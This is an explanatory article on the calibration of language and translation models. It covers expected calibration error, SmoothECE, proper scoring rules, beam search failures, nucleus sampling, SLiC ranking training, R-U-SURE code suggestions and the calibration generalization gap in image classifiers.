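# Calibration of text-generating models and how to train for it

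## What it means for a text generator to be calibrated

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates it with a weather forecaster, an example the statistician A. Philip Dawid described in 1982. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and drawing one at random. If those probabilities are calibrated, 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are right, and a user who needs better odds knows to check.

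The weather forecaster makes one kind of forecast about one kind of event. A text generator assigns probabilities to single words, whole answers, the meanings of answers and long documents, and it can also state its confidence as a percentage. Any of these can be calibrated while the others are not. People disagree about whether language models are calibrated partly because they have measured different probabilities.

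### From tokens to the probability of a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next token. If it picks "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

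The probability of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a text of any length. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁ to y_T,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

Such products shrink quickly. If every token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, the sentence has a probability of 0.12. A 200-token passage with the same per-token probability has a probability of less than one in a billion. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. To compare answers of different lengths, they often take the T-th root of the product, which is 0.9 for the 20-token sentence.

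A rule for the next token and a probability distribution over whole documents are thus equivalent. Kalai and Vempala point out that any language model can either predict the next token of existing text or generate new text, although people want different things from a predictor and a generator.

### Measuring calibration

Checking the calibration of a model's answers takes two pieces of information for each question: whether the answer is right, and the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. One can read confidence from the token probabilities, from the share of repeated samples that agree, or from a number the model writes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the ideal as

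P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is a property of a collection of answers. A single answer, whether right or wrong, cannot show that a confidence of 0.8 was a mistake.

The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It is easy to compute by hand. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has a confidence of 0.9 in 60 of its answers, and 45 of those are right, which is an accuracy of 0.75. It has a confidence of 0.6 in the other 40, and 26 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05. Weighting each by its share of the questions gives

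ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The model is overconfident where its confidence is 0.9 and slightly underconfident where it is 0.6. Both errors add to ECE, but they partly cancel in the averages. Mean confidence is 0.78 and overall accuracy is 0.71, so comparing only these would show a difference of just 0.07 and understate the miscalibration.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. The model described above has one point below the diagonal, at (0.9, 0.75), and one above it, at (0.6, 0.65). *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the diagram back to tables that meteorologists were drawing up by 1920. The diagram alone does not show how many answers each point represents, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few.

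In practice, a model's confidences rarely take only two values. One answer may have a confidence of 0.8731 and another 0.8764, so too few answers share the same confidence to compute an accuracy for it. The standard remedy is to sort the answers by confidence into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The result depends on the choice of bins. In the worked example, ten bins keep the two groups apart and give an ECE of 0.11, while two bins put all 100 answers in the upper bin and give an ECE of 0.07 for the same model.

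ECE can jump when forecasts barely change, and no choice of bins removes this flaw. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to each of a thousand events, and half of them happen. Her ECE is 0. Now suppose she gives 0.51 to every event that happens and 0.49 to every event that does not. All of the events at 0.51 happen and none of those at 0.49 do, so the gap between forecast and frequency is 0.49 in both groups. Her ECE has risen from 0 to 0.49 because her forecasts moved by 0.01. In a sense the new value is correct, since a forecast of 0.51 is now a sure sign that the event will happen. But a measure that jumps like this is hard to estimate from limited data. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) still describes ECE as by far the most common measure in the literature.

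Błasiok and Nakkiran designed SmoothECE to behave better. For each forecast, they take the residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast, and spread it over neighbouring forecast values with a bell-shaped curve. They then add up the curves and measure the total size of the result. In the example just given, the residuals of +0.49 and −0.49 belong to forecasts only 0.02 apart, so their curves overlap and largely cancel.

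The width of the curve determines how much cancels. A very narrow curve brings back the old ECE, and a very wide one smooths away real errors. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the width that equals the error it produces. The error falls as the width grows, so exactly one width satisfies this, and a simple search finds it. For the forecaster at 0.49 and 0.51, the width and the error are both about 0.06. They also prove that SmoothECE always lies between half the "distance to calibration" (roughly, how far the forecasts would have to move on average to become perfectly calibrated) and twice the square root of that distance. The upper limit is loose, because a forecaster only 0.01 away from calibration could in principle score 0.2.

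In their own demonstration, they shifted a set of nearly calibrated forecasts by at most 0.05 each. ECE with 20 bins rose from 0.06 to 0.31, while SmoothECE barely changed. They do not recommend SmoothECE everywhere. For example, Finnish rain forecasters give only multiples of 10%, so their forecasts fall into natural bins and binning works well.

Neither measure is hard to compute, yet developers rarely report either. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They offer this as an illustration rather than a full survey. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include such results.

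### Scores that favour the true probability

ECE describes a batch of forecasts. Training a model calls for a score on each forecast, and that score should give no incentive to misreport. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

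Log loss, also called cross-entropy, meets the condition. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. For an event with true probability p and a forecast q, the expected log loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the loss is lowest only at q = p. With p = 0.7 and natural logarithms, the expected loss is 0.611 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.693 for a forecast of 0.5, and 0.765 for a forecast of 0.9.

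Even the perfect forecaster pays 0.611, because the event is uncertain. That unavoidable part is the entropy of the event: the expected log loss of someone who forecasts with the true probabilities. The excess above it, 0.154 for the forecast of 0.9, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the forecast from the truth. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. In general, then,

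expected log loss = entropy of the truth + KL divergence from truth to forecast.

The identity also holds for text, where log loss is the average negative log probability that a model gives to the tokens of real writing. Training can't reduce the entropy of human language, so a model can lower its expected log loss only by bringing its distribution closer to that of the text.

The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is also strictly proper. Its expected value is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest at q = p. The two rules differ most in their penalty for confident mistakes. As the probability given to an event that then happens approaches zero, the log loss grows without limit, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1.

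Some scores that look reasonable are not proper. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome as a counterexample. If an event's true probability is 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 0.30. A forecaster scored by this rule minimizes expected loss by rounding every probability to 0 or 1.

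Proper scores also measure how well forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, which ECE does not. In a town where it rains on 26 days in 100, one forecaster might give a 26% chance every day. Another might give 90% on 20 days, 18 of them wet, and 10% on the other 80, 8 of them wet. Both have an ECE of zero, but the constant forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.19 for the constant forecast and 0.09 for the varied one.

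*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a language model can achieve zero ECE by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, even though this treats right and wrong answers alike. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are each right 90% of the time, and credit the calibrated one with flagging its errors. But a model that always reported a confidence of 0.9 would also be calibrated, and it would flag nothing. Flagging errors requires discrimination, which researchers often measure by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Constant confidence scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidences.

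### What can be calibrated in a generator

A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has one obvious probability to test. A generator has several, and a single question is enough to separate them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use "What is the capital of France?", to which a model might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's possible replies have these probabilities:

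| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 |
| It's Paris | 0.25 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.25 |
| The capital of France is Lyon | 0.05 |
| Rome | 0.05 |

Calibration can be defined for the next token. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40 as the opening word and "The" a probability of 0.30. These probabilities are calibrated if, across many contexts, tokens given a probability of 0.40 turn out to be the next token of real text 40% of the time. The 0.40 for "Paris" mostly reflects uncertainty about phrasing and very little about geography. On a multiple-choice test, where the whole answer is a single letter, next-token calibration amounts to calibration of the answer. In other settings, next-token calibration is a weak requirement. Kalai and Vempala give the example of trigram models, which predict each token from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated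 at the level of tokens but mostly write gibberish.

Calibration can also be defined for a set of sequences. The probability of a set is the sum of the probabilities of the texts in it, so replies that begin with "The" have a probability of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. Any yes-or-no property of a text, such as being shorter than ten words or containing a particular name, defines a set. A model is calibrated for that property if, over the many prompts where it gives the set a probability of 0.30, the real texts fall inside the set 30% of the time. There are usually too many possible texts to sum over, so researchers sample texts from the model and count how many fall in the set.

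For someone who wants an answer, the most useful way to group replies is by meaning. Here "Paris" in all its wordings has probability 0.90, and Lyon and Rome have 0.05 each. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate such probabilities by sampling many replies to each question and using another language model to reduce each reply to a short answer. The share of the most common answer is the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that among questions where the most common answer has a 70% share, that answer is right 70% of the time. Next-token training doesn't directly optimize for this, but they find that models with no other training are often semantically calibrated.

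Counting can't measure calibration for a long story or essay, because no two samples are alike and there is no right answer to compare them with. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study a property that requires neither matching samples nor a right answer. A model is entropy calibrated when the entropy of its own text, which is the average negative log probability it gives to what it generates, equals its log loss on human text. With too much entropy the writing becomes incoherent, and with too little it becomes repetitive.

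Entropy, too, mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content. In the table, it is 1.36 over the five replies but only 0.39 over the three meanings, so most of the uncertainty is about how to phrase the answer. Because entropy calibration compares two averages, a model could satisfy it exactly and still name the wrong capital.

Finally, a model can write its confidence down, as in "Confidence: 80%". *ConfTuner* (2025) stresses that a stated confidence is itself a sequence of tokens. The way a model generates text does not tie that 80% to the 0.90 probability it gives to Paris, though the two measures might agree after suitable training or by luck. Most users see only the written number, but someone with access to the model's internals can read both.

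*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the probability a model assigns to an answer can depend heavily on the text before it. For five open models and four sets of questions, Kim and Kang held fixed each answer, its stated confidence and the verdict on whether it was right, then measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different preceding text. This probability, averaged over the answer's tokens, had a mean of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. Token probability also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably after the original prompt, with an AUROC of 0.757 instead of 0.568. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so the choice of prompt determined which kind of confidence did better. All five models had been trained to follow instructions, and the effect was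 weaker in versions without that training.

The kinds of calibration are also measured against different standards. Next-token probabilities, properties of text and entropy are compared with what people write, while semantic and stated confidence are compared with correct answers. The two standards differ wherever people write false things.

### How training acts on the probabilities

Developers train a language model in stages, and not every stage uses a proper scoring rule. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining adjusts the network to lower its log loss on a very large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this model. Pretraining and some further training of the same kind produce a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to be helpful.

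Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the log loss but trains on chosen examples of prompts and responses. Preference training then uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to those judgements and train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on the pairs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The "Think" version of Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order.

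That version also writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the final answer. To adjust a trained model with little compute, researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

The change of objective matters because a reward for correctness is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose one answer to a question has a 70% chance of being right and the only alternative has 30%. A model that gives the likelier answer with probability q earns an expected reward of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. This is one minus the expected absolute loss, which is therefore also optimized at q = 1, whereas the expected log loss is lowest at q = 0.7.

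A developer can also leave the trained weights alone and correct the probabilities afterwards. The simplest method is temperature scaling. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each option, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number T before the softmax is applied. If two options have logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. With T = 2, they become 0.73 and 0.27. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on examples the model did not train on. Scaling doesn't change the order of the options, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same.

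Guo and colleagues found this crude correction surprisingly effective on classifiers. It cut one image-recognition network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. But a single temperature moves every top probability in the same direction, so no value of T can correct the model in the worked example, whose 0.9 should be 0.75 and whose 0.6 should be 0.65.

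## Comparing a translation model's probabilities with human translations

To check forecasts of a 30% chance of rain, one needs many days with that forecast. A translation model's probabilities are harder to check. An English sentence has many acceptable French translations, and the model gives each of them a probability, but the data usually contain only one human translation, the reference. Going through all the possible outputs is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 40,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹² sequences of 20 pieces.

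In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) examined whether a model's distribution over translations matches that of human translators, in what they called the first analysis of its kind. They could not compare the two distributions directly, so they tested several conditions that must hold if the distributions match. Each test can prove a mismatch, but passing one is little evidence of a match on its own.

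The main model translated English into French and was trained to minimize log loss on 35.5 million sentence pairs. It was a strong system for its day. On a sample of 500 sentences, professional translators preferred its output to the reference translation 46.4% of the time, and preferred the reference 42.0% of the time.

### Beam search and its failures

A translation system normally looks for the most probable translation instead of drawing one at random. An exact search would take too long, so most systems use beam search. The program keeps the k most probable partial translations, extends each with every possible next token, and again keeps the k most probable. A typical value for k, the beam width, is 5.

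Ott and colleagues measured how much of the model's probability they could find by sampling and by beam search. The translations from 10,000 samples per sentence had a combined probability of only 24.9%. Beam search found 14.6% with just five translations at width 5, and 22.4% at width 200. Beam search was efficient, but most of the probability was on translations that neither method found.

Wider beams find more probable translations, but researchers already knew that these are often worse. Ott and colleagues traced much of this decline in quality to faulty training data. In 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs, the supposed translation was largely a copy of the source sentence, sharing at least half of its words. The French model also produced such copies, and their share of its outputs rose from 2.6% at beam width 1 to 3.5% at width 20.

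To test whether the copies were the cause, the researchers trained English–German models on cleaner data in which they had replaced a known share of the translations with copies of the source sentences. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short runs of words a translation shares with the reference. Copies in just 1% of the pairs lowered the score at a beam width of 20 by 3.3 points. With copies in 10%, scores fell by more than half at every width except 1.

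The token probabilities explain why beam width matters. The model gives the first copied word a low probability, close to the actual rate of copying in the training data. After about three copied tokens, it gives further copying a probability close to 1. As an invented example, suppose the first copied token has a probability of 0.02 and the next 19 have 0.99 each. The whole copy then has a probability of 0.017, while a good translation with 20 tokens at 0.8 each has 0.012. A narrow beam drops the copy at the first token because other openings are more likely, but a wide beam keeps it long enough for its total probability to exceed that of the good translation.

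Even a perfectly fitted model can return a copy of the source sentence. If human translators would render a sentence in hundreds of ways, each translation may have a probability of 1% or less. A copy with a probability of 2% would then be the most probable output. Ott and colleagues filtered the training data and discarded outputs that overlapped too much with the source. Together, these two remedies gained 0.5 BLEU points and removed most of the decline.

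### Right totals, wrong sentences

Ott and colleagues used random samples to judge the model separately from the search. Word frequencies in these samples were about the same as in human translations, except for very rare words, while beam search overused common words. In a controlled test, they replaced each of ten words in the training data with one of two substitutes at a known rate. Samples from the retrained model reproduced that rate, but beam search overused the more common substitute.

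They then tested set-level calibration on whole translations. For each English sentence, they took the set S of 200 translations from a wide beam search and summed the model's probabilities for them to get p(S). They grouped the sentences by p(S) and compared these probabilities with how often S contained the human translation. One human translation per sentence is enough because the test pools many sentences. The frequencies matched the probabilities very closely.

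The test compares the total probability the model gives to S with how often human translations fall in S, so it cannot show whether the probability within S is distributed correctly among its members. It also doesn't measure the quality of translations outside S, where 77.6% of the model's probability lies on average. Human translations fall outside S about as often, but the model's translations there could be much worse.

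The copying experiment shows that a model can give a set of translations the correct total probability while getting the individual probabilities wrong. When Ott and colleagues sampled from the models they had trained on data containing copies, exact copies were too rare at low noise levels and too common at high ones. But the models also produced partial copies, which the training data did not contain. Counting exact and partial copies together gave the correct rate. Suppose 2% of the training translations are exact copies, and a model gives 0.5% to exact copies and 1.5% to versions with a few words changed. Its total for the set is correct, but it underestimates the exact copies and produces near-copies that are absent from the training data. Ott and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that neural networks can't easily put probability on one sequence without also putting some on similar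 ones, because they are smooth functions.

Samples from the model also differed more from each other than human translations did. Two human translations of the same sentence had an average BLEU of 44.5 in French and 32.1 in German, compared with 28.6 and 24.2 for two model samples. BLEU penalizes some valid translations, for example when a synonym has a different grammatical gender and changes the endings of the words around it. This does not obviously explain the gap, because it lowers the scores of human translations too.

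Ott and colleagues also paid ten more translators to translate 500 sentences each into French and German. In French, the five outputs of a narrow beam had an average BLEU of 65.7 against the nearest human translation, but on average they matched most closely with only 1.9 of the ten translations. Two hundred random samples covered 7.4 of the ten, with a lower average BLEU of 39.1. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) attributes the benefit of training a smaller model on several sampled translations to the variety among them.

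The model's probabilities could be compared directly with human translations for one sentence, "(The President cut off the speaker)", which appears almost 800 times in the French training data with 36 different translations. The model's distribution over these translations was close to the real one. Most sentences have only one translation in the training data, so the model has to infer the alternatives.

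### Other translation models

The evidence above all comes from one architecture. In *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, Kumar and Sarawagi (2019) checked the next-token probabilities of six other published models. They gave each model the correct preceding words, so its earlier mistakes could not affect the result. Using a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that covers every candidate token, weighted by its probability, they found errors from 2.9% to 9.8%. Five of the six models were overconfident. In the top confidence bin of an English–Vietnamese model, average confidence was 0.98 and accuracy was 0.82.

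The end-of-sequence token, which ends the translation, was the worst calibrated. When one English–German model predicted this token with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, the prediction was right only 60% of the time. Kumar and Sarawagi also looked at attention, the mechanism that weights the source words before each prediction. The model averages the source words using these weights, so its next-token probabilities may not reflect how uncertain the weighting was. Calibration was generally worse where attention was spread over many words. The Vietnamese model's calibration error was 13.0% in those cases and 9.0% elsewhere. One German–English model showed this pattern only among its confident predictions.

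They attribute the failures of wide beams to miscalibrated token probabilities, and give a small example in which the correct output is "That's awesome". A model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 instead of the correct 0.7, and "It's" 0.4 instead of 0.3. The probability of "awesome" after "That's" is 0.6, and that of "ok" after "It's" is 0.91. A beam of width 1 selects "That's" and produces the correct output. A beam of width 2 selects "It's ok", because 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364 is slightly higher than 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With the correct probabilities, "That's awesome" would score 0.42 and "It's ok" 0.27.

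Kumar and Sarawagi corrected the models with a temperature that varied from token to token, depending on the spread of attention and the token's own probability. They also lowered the probability of stopping while much of the source was still untranslated. Together, these changes cut the Vietnamese model's error from 9.8% to 3.5% and raised its BLEU from 26.2 to 26.6. A single temperature reduced the error almost as far but lowered BLEU to 26.0. For the only Transformer tested, the architecture behind today's language models, widening the beam from 4 to 12 lowered BLEU by 1.2 points before the correction and by 0.4 after it. The correction made the decline slightly worse in one of the other models. Some of the examples used to fit the correction came from the same data as these beam-width tests, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

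This explanation and the one about copies can both be true. Kumar and Sarawagi tested a French model from the toolkit Ott and colleagues used and found it well calibrated. They could not explain why it differed from their six models.

Translation models don't always spread their probability too widely. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) reused the ten extra German translations that Ott and colleagues had collected for each of their 500 sentences. They measured how much two translations of a sentence differ in wording, grammar and meaning, first for pairs of human translations and then for pairs of samples from a newer Transformer. This time the model's samples varied less than the human translations. In story writing and dialogue, where people vary more, the generators varied more than people. The translation result doesn't contradict the 2018 one, because the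 model and the measure were both different.

Tests like these need several references for each input, but *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) describes using a single set of references as common practice. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks whose target distribution is known in advance. It compares the outputs of 12 language models with those targets before and after fine-tuning, including on 12 families of distributions held out from training.

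### Why the likeliest text is not human-like

Even without copies or miscalibrated tokens, the most probable text would not look like ordinary writing. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. A perfectly calibrated model of the coin would also give that sequence the highest probability, even though it would almost never occur.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used perplexity to show how far apart the likeliest text and human text are for GPT-2 Large, OpenAI's language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Text with a perplexity of 12 is about as hard to predict as a random pick from 12 equally likely tokens.

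| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the difference is intrinsic to language. People avoid stating the obvious, so it would be strange for them to write a text in which every word is predictable. The coin example suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gap, which is that any random source produces sequences less probable than its most likely one. This doesn't explain the loops. In GPT-2, each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of another. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between loops and repetition in the training data, and reduced the loops by making the model attend less to repeated words during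 training. The problem persists in some newer systems. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which studies models that read text from images, concludes that the problem has no single cause that can be fixed directly.

Random sampling avoids loops, but the text becomes incoherent and its perplexity is nearly twice that of human text. In the previous section's terms, GPT-2 has too much entropy, and the problem tends to grow with length. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together get too much probability. They propose nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales them and discards the rest. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding tokens below some threshold can guarantee that every remaining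 token has a nonzero true probability. However, a threshold also removes some tokens that people use. The truncated distribution gives these tokens zero probability, so its log loss is infinite on any human text that contains one.

### Calibration as ranking

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, used training to address the failures of beam search. They called a model's sequence probabilities uncalibrated when they don't rank its outputs by quality. They attributed this to training with only one good output per input, which doesn't teach the model to compare plausible outputs.

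Their method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), starts from a fine-tuned model and has it generate several candidates for each training input. It scores each candidate by its similarity to the reference, using the model's own internal representations. It then takes pairs made up of a better candidate y₊ and a worse one y₋, and trains on the loss

max(0, β − log P(y₊) + log P(y₋)).

A second term keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss reaches zero once the better candidate is e^β times as probable as the worse one, or about 2.7 times for β = 1.

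On four summarization datasets, this loss raised the average overlap with reference summaries by about 4%. Before SLiC, the fine-tuned models produced worse summaries when the search considered too many candidates, but afterward quality kept rising with the number of candidates. On one dataset, the share of summaries with repeated phrases fell from 0.90% to 0.12%.

SLiC improves something closer to discrimination, the property that AUROC measures. It does not aim to make probabilities match frequencies. If translators use two wordings equally often, a calibrated model gives them equal probabilities, whereas SLiC trains the model to give a higher probability to the one closer to the single reference.

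The method soon became a form of preference training. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) kept the loss but used human preferences to determine which candidate was better. Raters chose their 770-million-parameter model's summaries over those of a 6-billion-parameter RLHF model 66% of the time, although the two were about even after accounting for length. Another group then measured the probabilities relative to those of the starting model, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this as a variant of DPO with a different loss function. Researchers still use the loss for preference training. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) trains Llama-3.1-8B with SLiC alongside DPO, and *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) includes the loss in its analysis.

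Some translation researchers still use "calibration" in Zhao's sense. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (Wu, Lei and Monz, 2025) trains a model to increase the correlation between the log probabilities of its translations and their scores from an automatic quality measure. After training on about 2,000 English sentences, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 90.0 on English–Spanish translation by a second automatic measure, compared with 87.7 for the version its developers had fine-tuned. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model could reach a perfect correlation even if its probabilities were far from any real frequency.

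### Samples as guesses at what a programmer wants

*R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) uses a model's samples as evidence about what a programmer intends, whereas the translation tests used them as evidence about the model. The programmer has written part of a file, and a code model proposes the rest. The programmer's intent is unknown, but a calibrated model's samples should be distributed like the programs that people in this position go on to write. R-U-SURE draws 31 samples, suggests the most probable one, and marks the parts that the programmer is likely to change.

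It chooses the marks that maximize a usefulness score, averaged over the samples. In a simplified version, an unmarked token scores 1 if the programmer keeps it and −1 if the programmer deletes it. A marked token scores 0.7 if kept and −0.3 if deleted, because a warned programmer spends time checking it but removes it more easily. If a share q of the samples contain the token, the expected score is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 for leaving it unmarked and 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3 for marking it, so marking is better when q is below 0.7.

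Johnson and colleagues tested the method on 45,000 completions of real files in four programming languages. It identified the code that needed editing better than token probabilities did, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed edits and false alarms) of 72, against 64 for the best threshold on token probability. Token probabilities are misleading in code for the same reason that beam search wrongly favored copies. After one doubtful choice, the tokens that depend on it can all be nearly certain.

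They also checked whether the real code behaved like another sample from the model. For each suggestion, they calculated how useful it would be to someone who wanted the real code and to someone who wanted each sampled program, then recorded where the real code ranked. If the real code behaved like another sample, every rank would be equally common. They plotted the ranks in a histogram, a check that weather forecasters also use, and the real code appeared fairly often at every position. In some cases, the suggestion was less useful for the real code than expected from the samples, which they call a possible sign of miscalibration. Because the histogram reduces each program to one number, even a perfectly flat histogram would not prove that the distributions match.

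The gap is clearer in the average scores. On a scale where an unmarked suggestion scores 0 against the real code, R-U-SURE's suggestions scored 113.8 on the samples used to choose the marks, 109.1 on a fresh sample and 84.4 on the real code. Choosing marks to suit particular samples can explain the first drop. The much larger second drop means that real programs differed from the suggestions more than the model's own samples did.

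Johnson and colleagues state that their method assumes a well-calibrated model, and they leave its behaviour with less well-calibrated models to future work. Under the simplified scores, if 80% of the samples contain a token but only 50% of programmers want it, R-U-SURE leaves it unmarked, for an estimated score of 0.6. The true expected score is 0, and marking the token would have raised it to 0.2. Drawing more samples would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong 80%.

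## Calibration on training data and on new data

A network with the lowest possible log loss on all the data it could encounter would be calibrated, because log loss is a proper scoring rule. But developers can only lower the loss on a finite set of training examples, while users rely on the network's probabilities for new ones. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) studied how well calibration carries over from training data to new data. Their experiments used image classifiers, so for language models their conclusions are hypotheses to test.

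They start from an inequality between the expected calibration error (ECE) on test data, which the network has not trained on, and on training data:

test ECE ≤ train ECE + |test ECE − train ECE|.

This is true of any two numbers, but it is useful because it separates two possible failures. A network may be miscalibrated even on the examples it trained on, or it may be calibrated on those but not on new ones. The last term, called the calibration generalization gap, measures the second failure.

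Carrell and colleagues then make two empirical claims about networks trained with log loss:

- Train ECE is close to zero throughout training, even while the network still makes many mistakes.
- The calibration generalization gap is no larger than the gap between test error and train error.

If both hold, test ECE is at most roughly the gap between training and test error. A network that is wrong about as often on new examples as on its training examples should therefore be well calibrated, even if its error rate is high.

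There is good reason to expect the first claim to hold. If a network had a confidence of 0.9 on training examples that it got right only 75% of the time, lowering those confidences would reduce its training loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) makes this link precise. The second claim has no similar argument to support it, and one can construct exceptions. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.99 on half of its training examples and 0.77 on the other half, and its accuracy equals its confidence in each half, for an overall error of 12%. On new data, its confidences are the same but its accuracy is 0.88 in both halves. The error is still 12%, so the error gap is zero, but test ECE is 0.11. Carrell and colleagues accept that neither claim always holds, and they leave the exact conditions as an open question.

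### Repeated images and fresh images

The experiments used CIFAR-5m, a dataset of small synthetic pictures. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, produced the pictures, and another network labelled them. The dataset has five million training images, enough to train a network without repeating an image. Carrell and colleagues kept only two of the ten classes, cars and trucks.

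Some networks trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, on a fixed set of 10,000 images. Others received new images in every epoch, so they saw about a million images once each. The total amount of training was the same, and only the repetition differed. Four of the six architectures were based on convolutions, which apply the same small filter across an image, and the other two were the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. None of the networks was pretrained.

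One ViT trained on repeated images was well calibrated early in training but later became overconfident. Until about batch 1,000, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images. It misclassified more than 20% of the test images during this period, but its confidence was suitably low. Test ECE was lowest around batch 608. By batch 992, the network was becoming overconfident, with most of its predictions at 0.9 or above. Test error was still falling while test ECE rose, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. By batch 4,032, the network had almost memorized the training set. Its train error and ECE were close to zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error.

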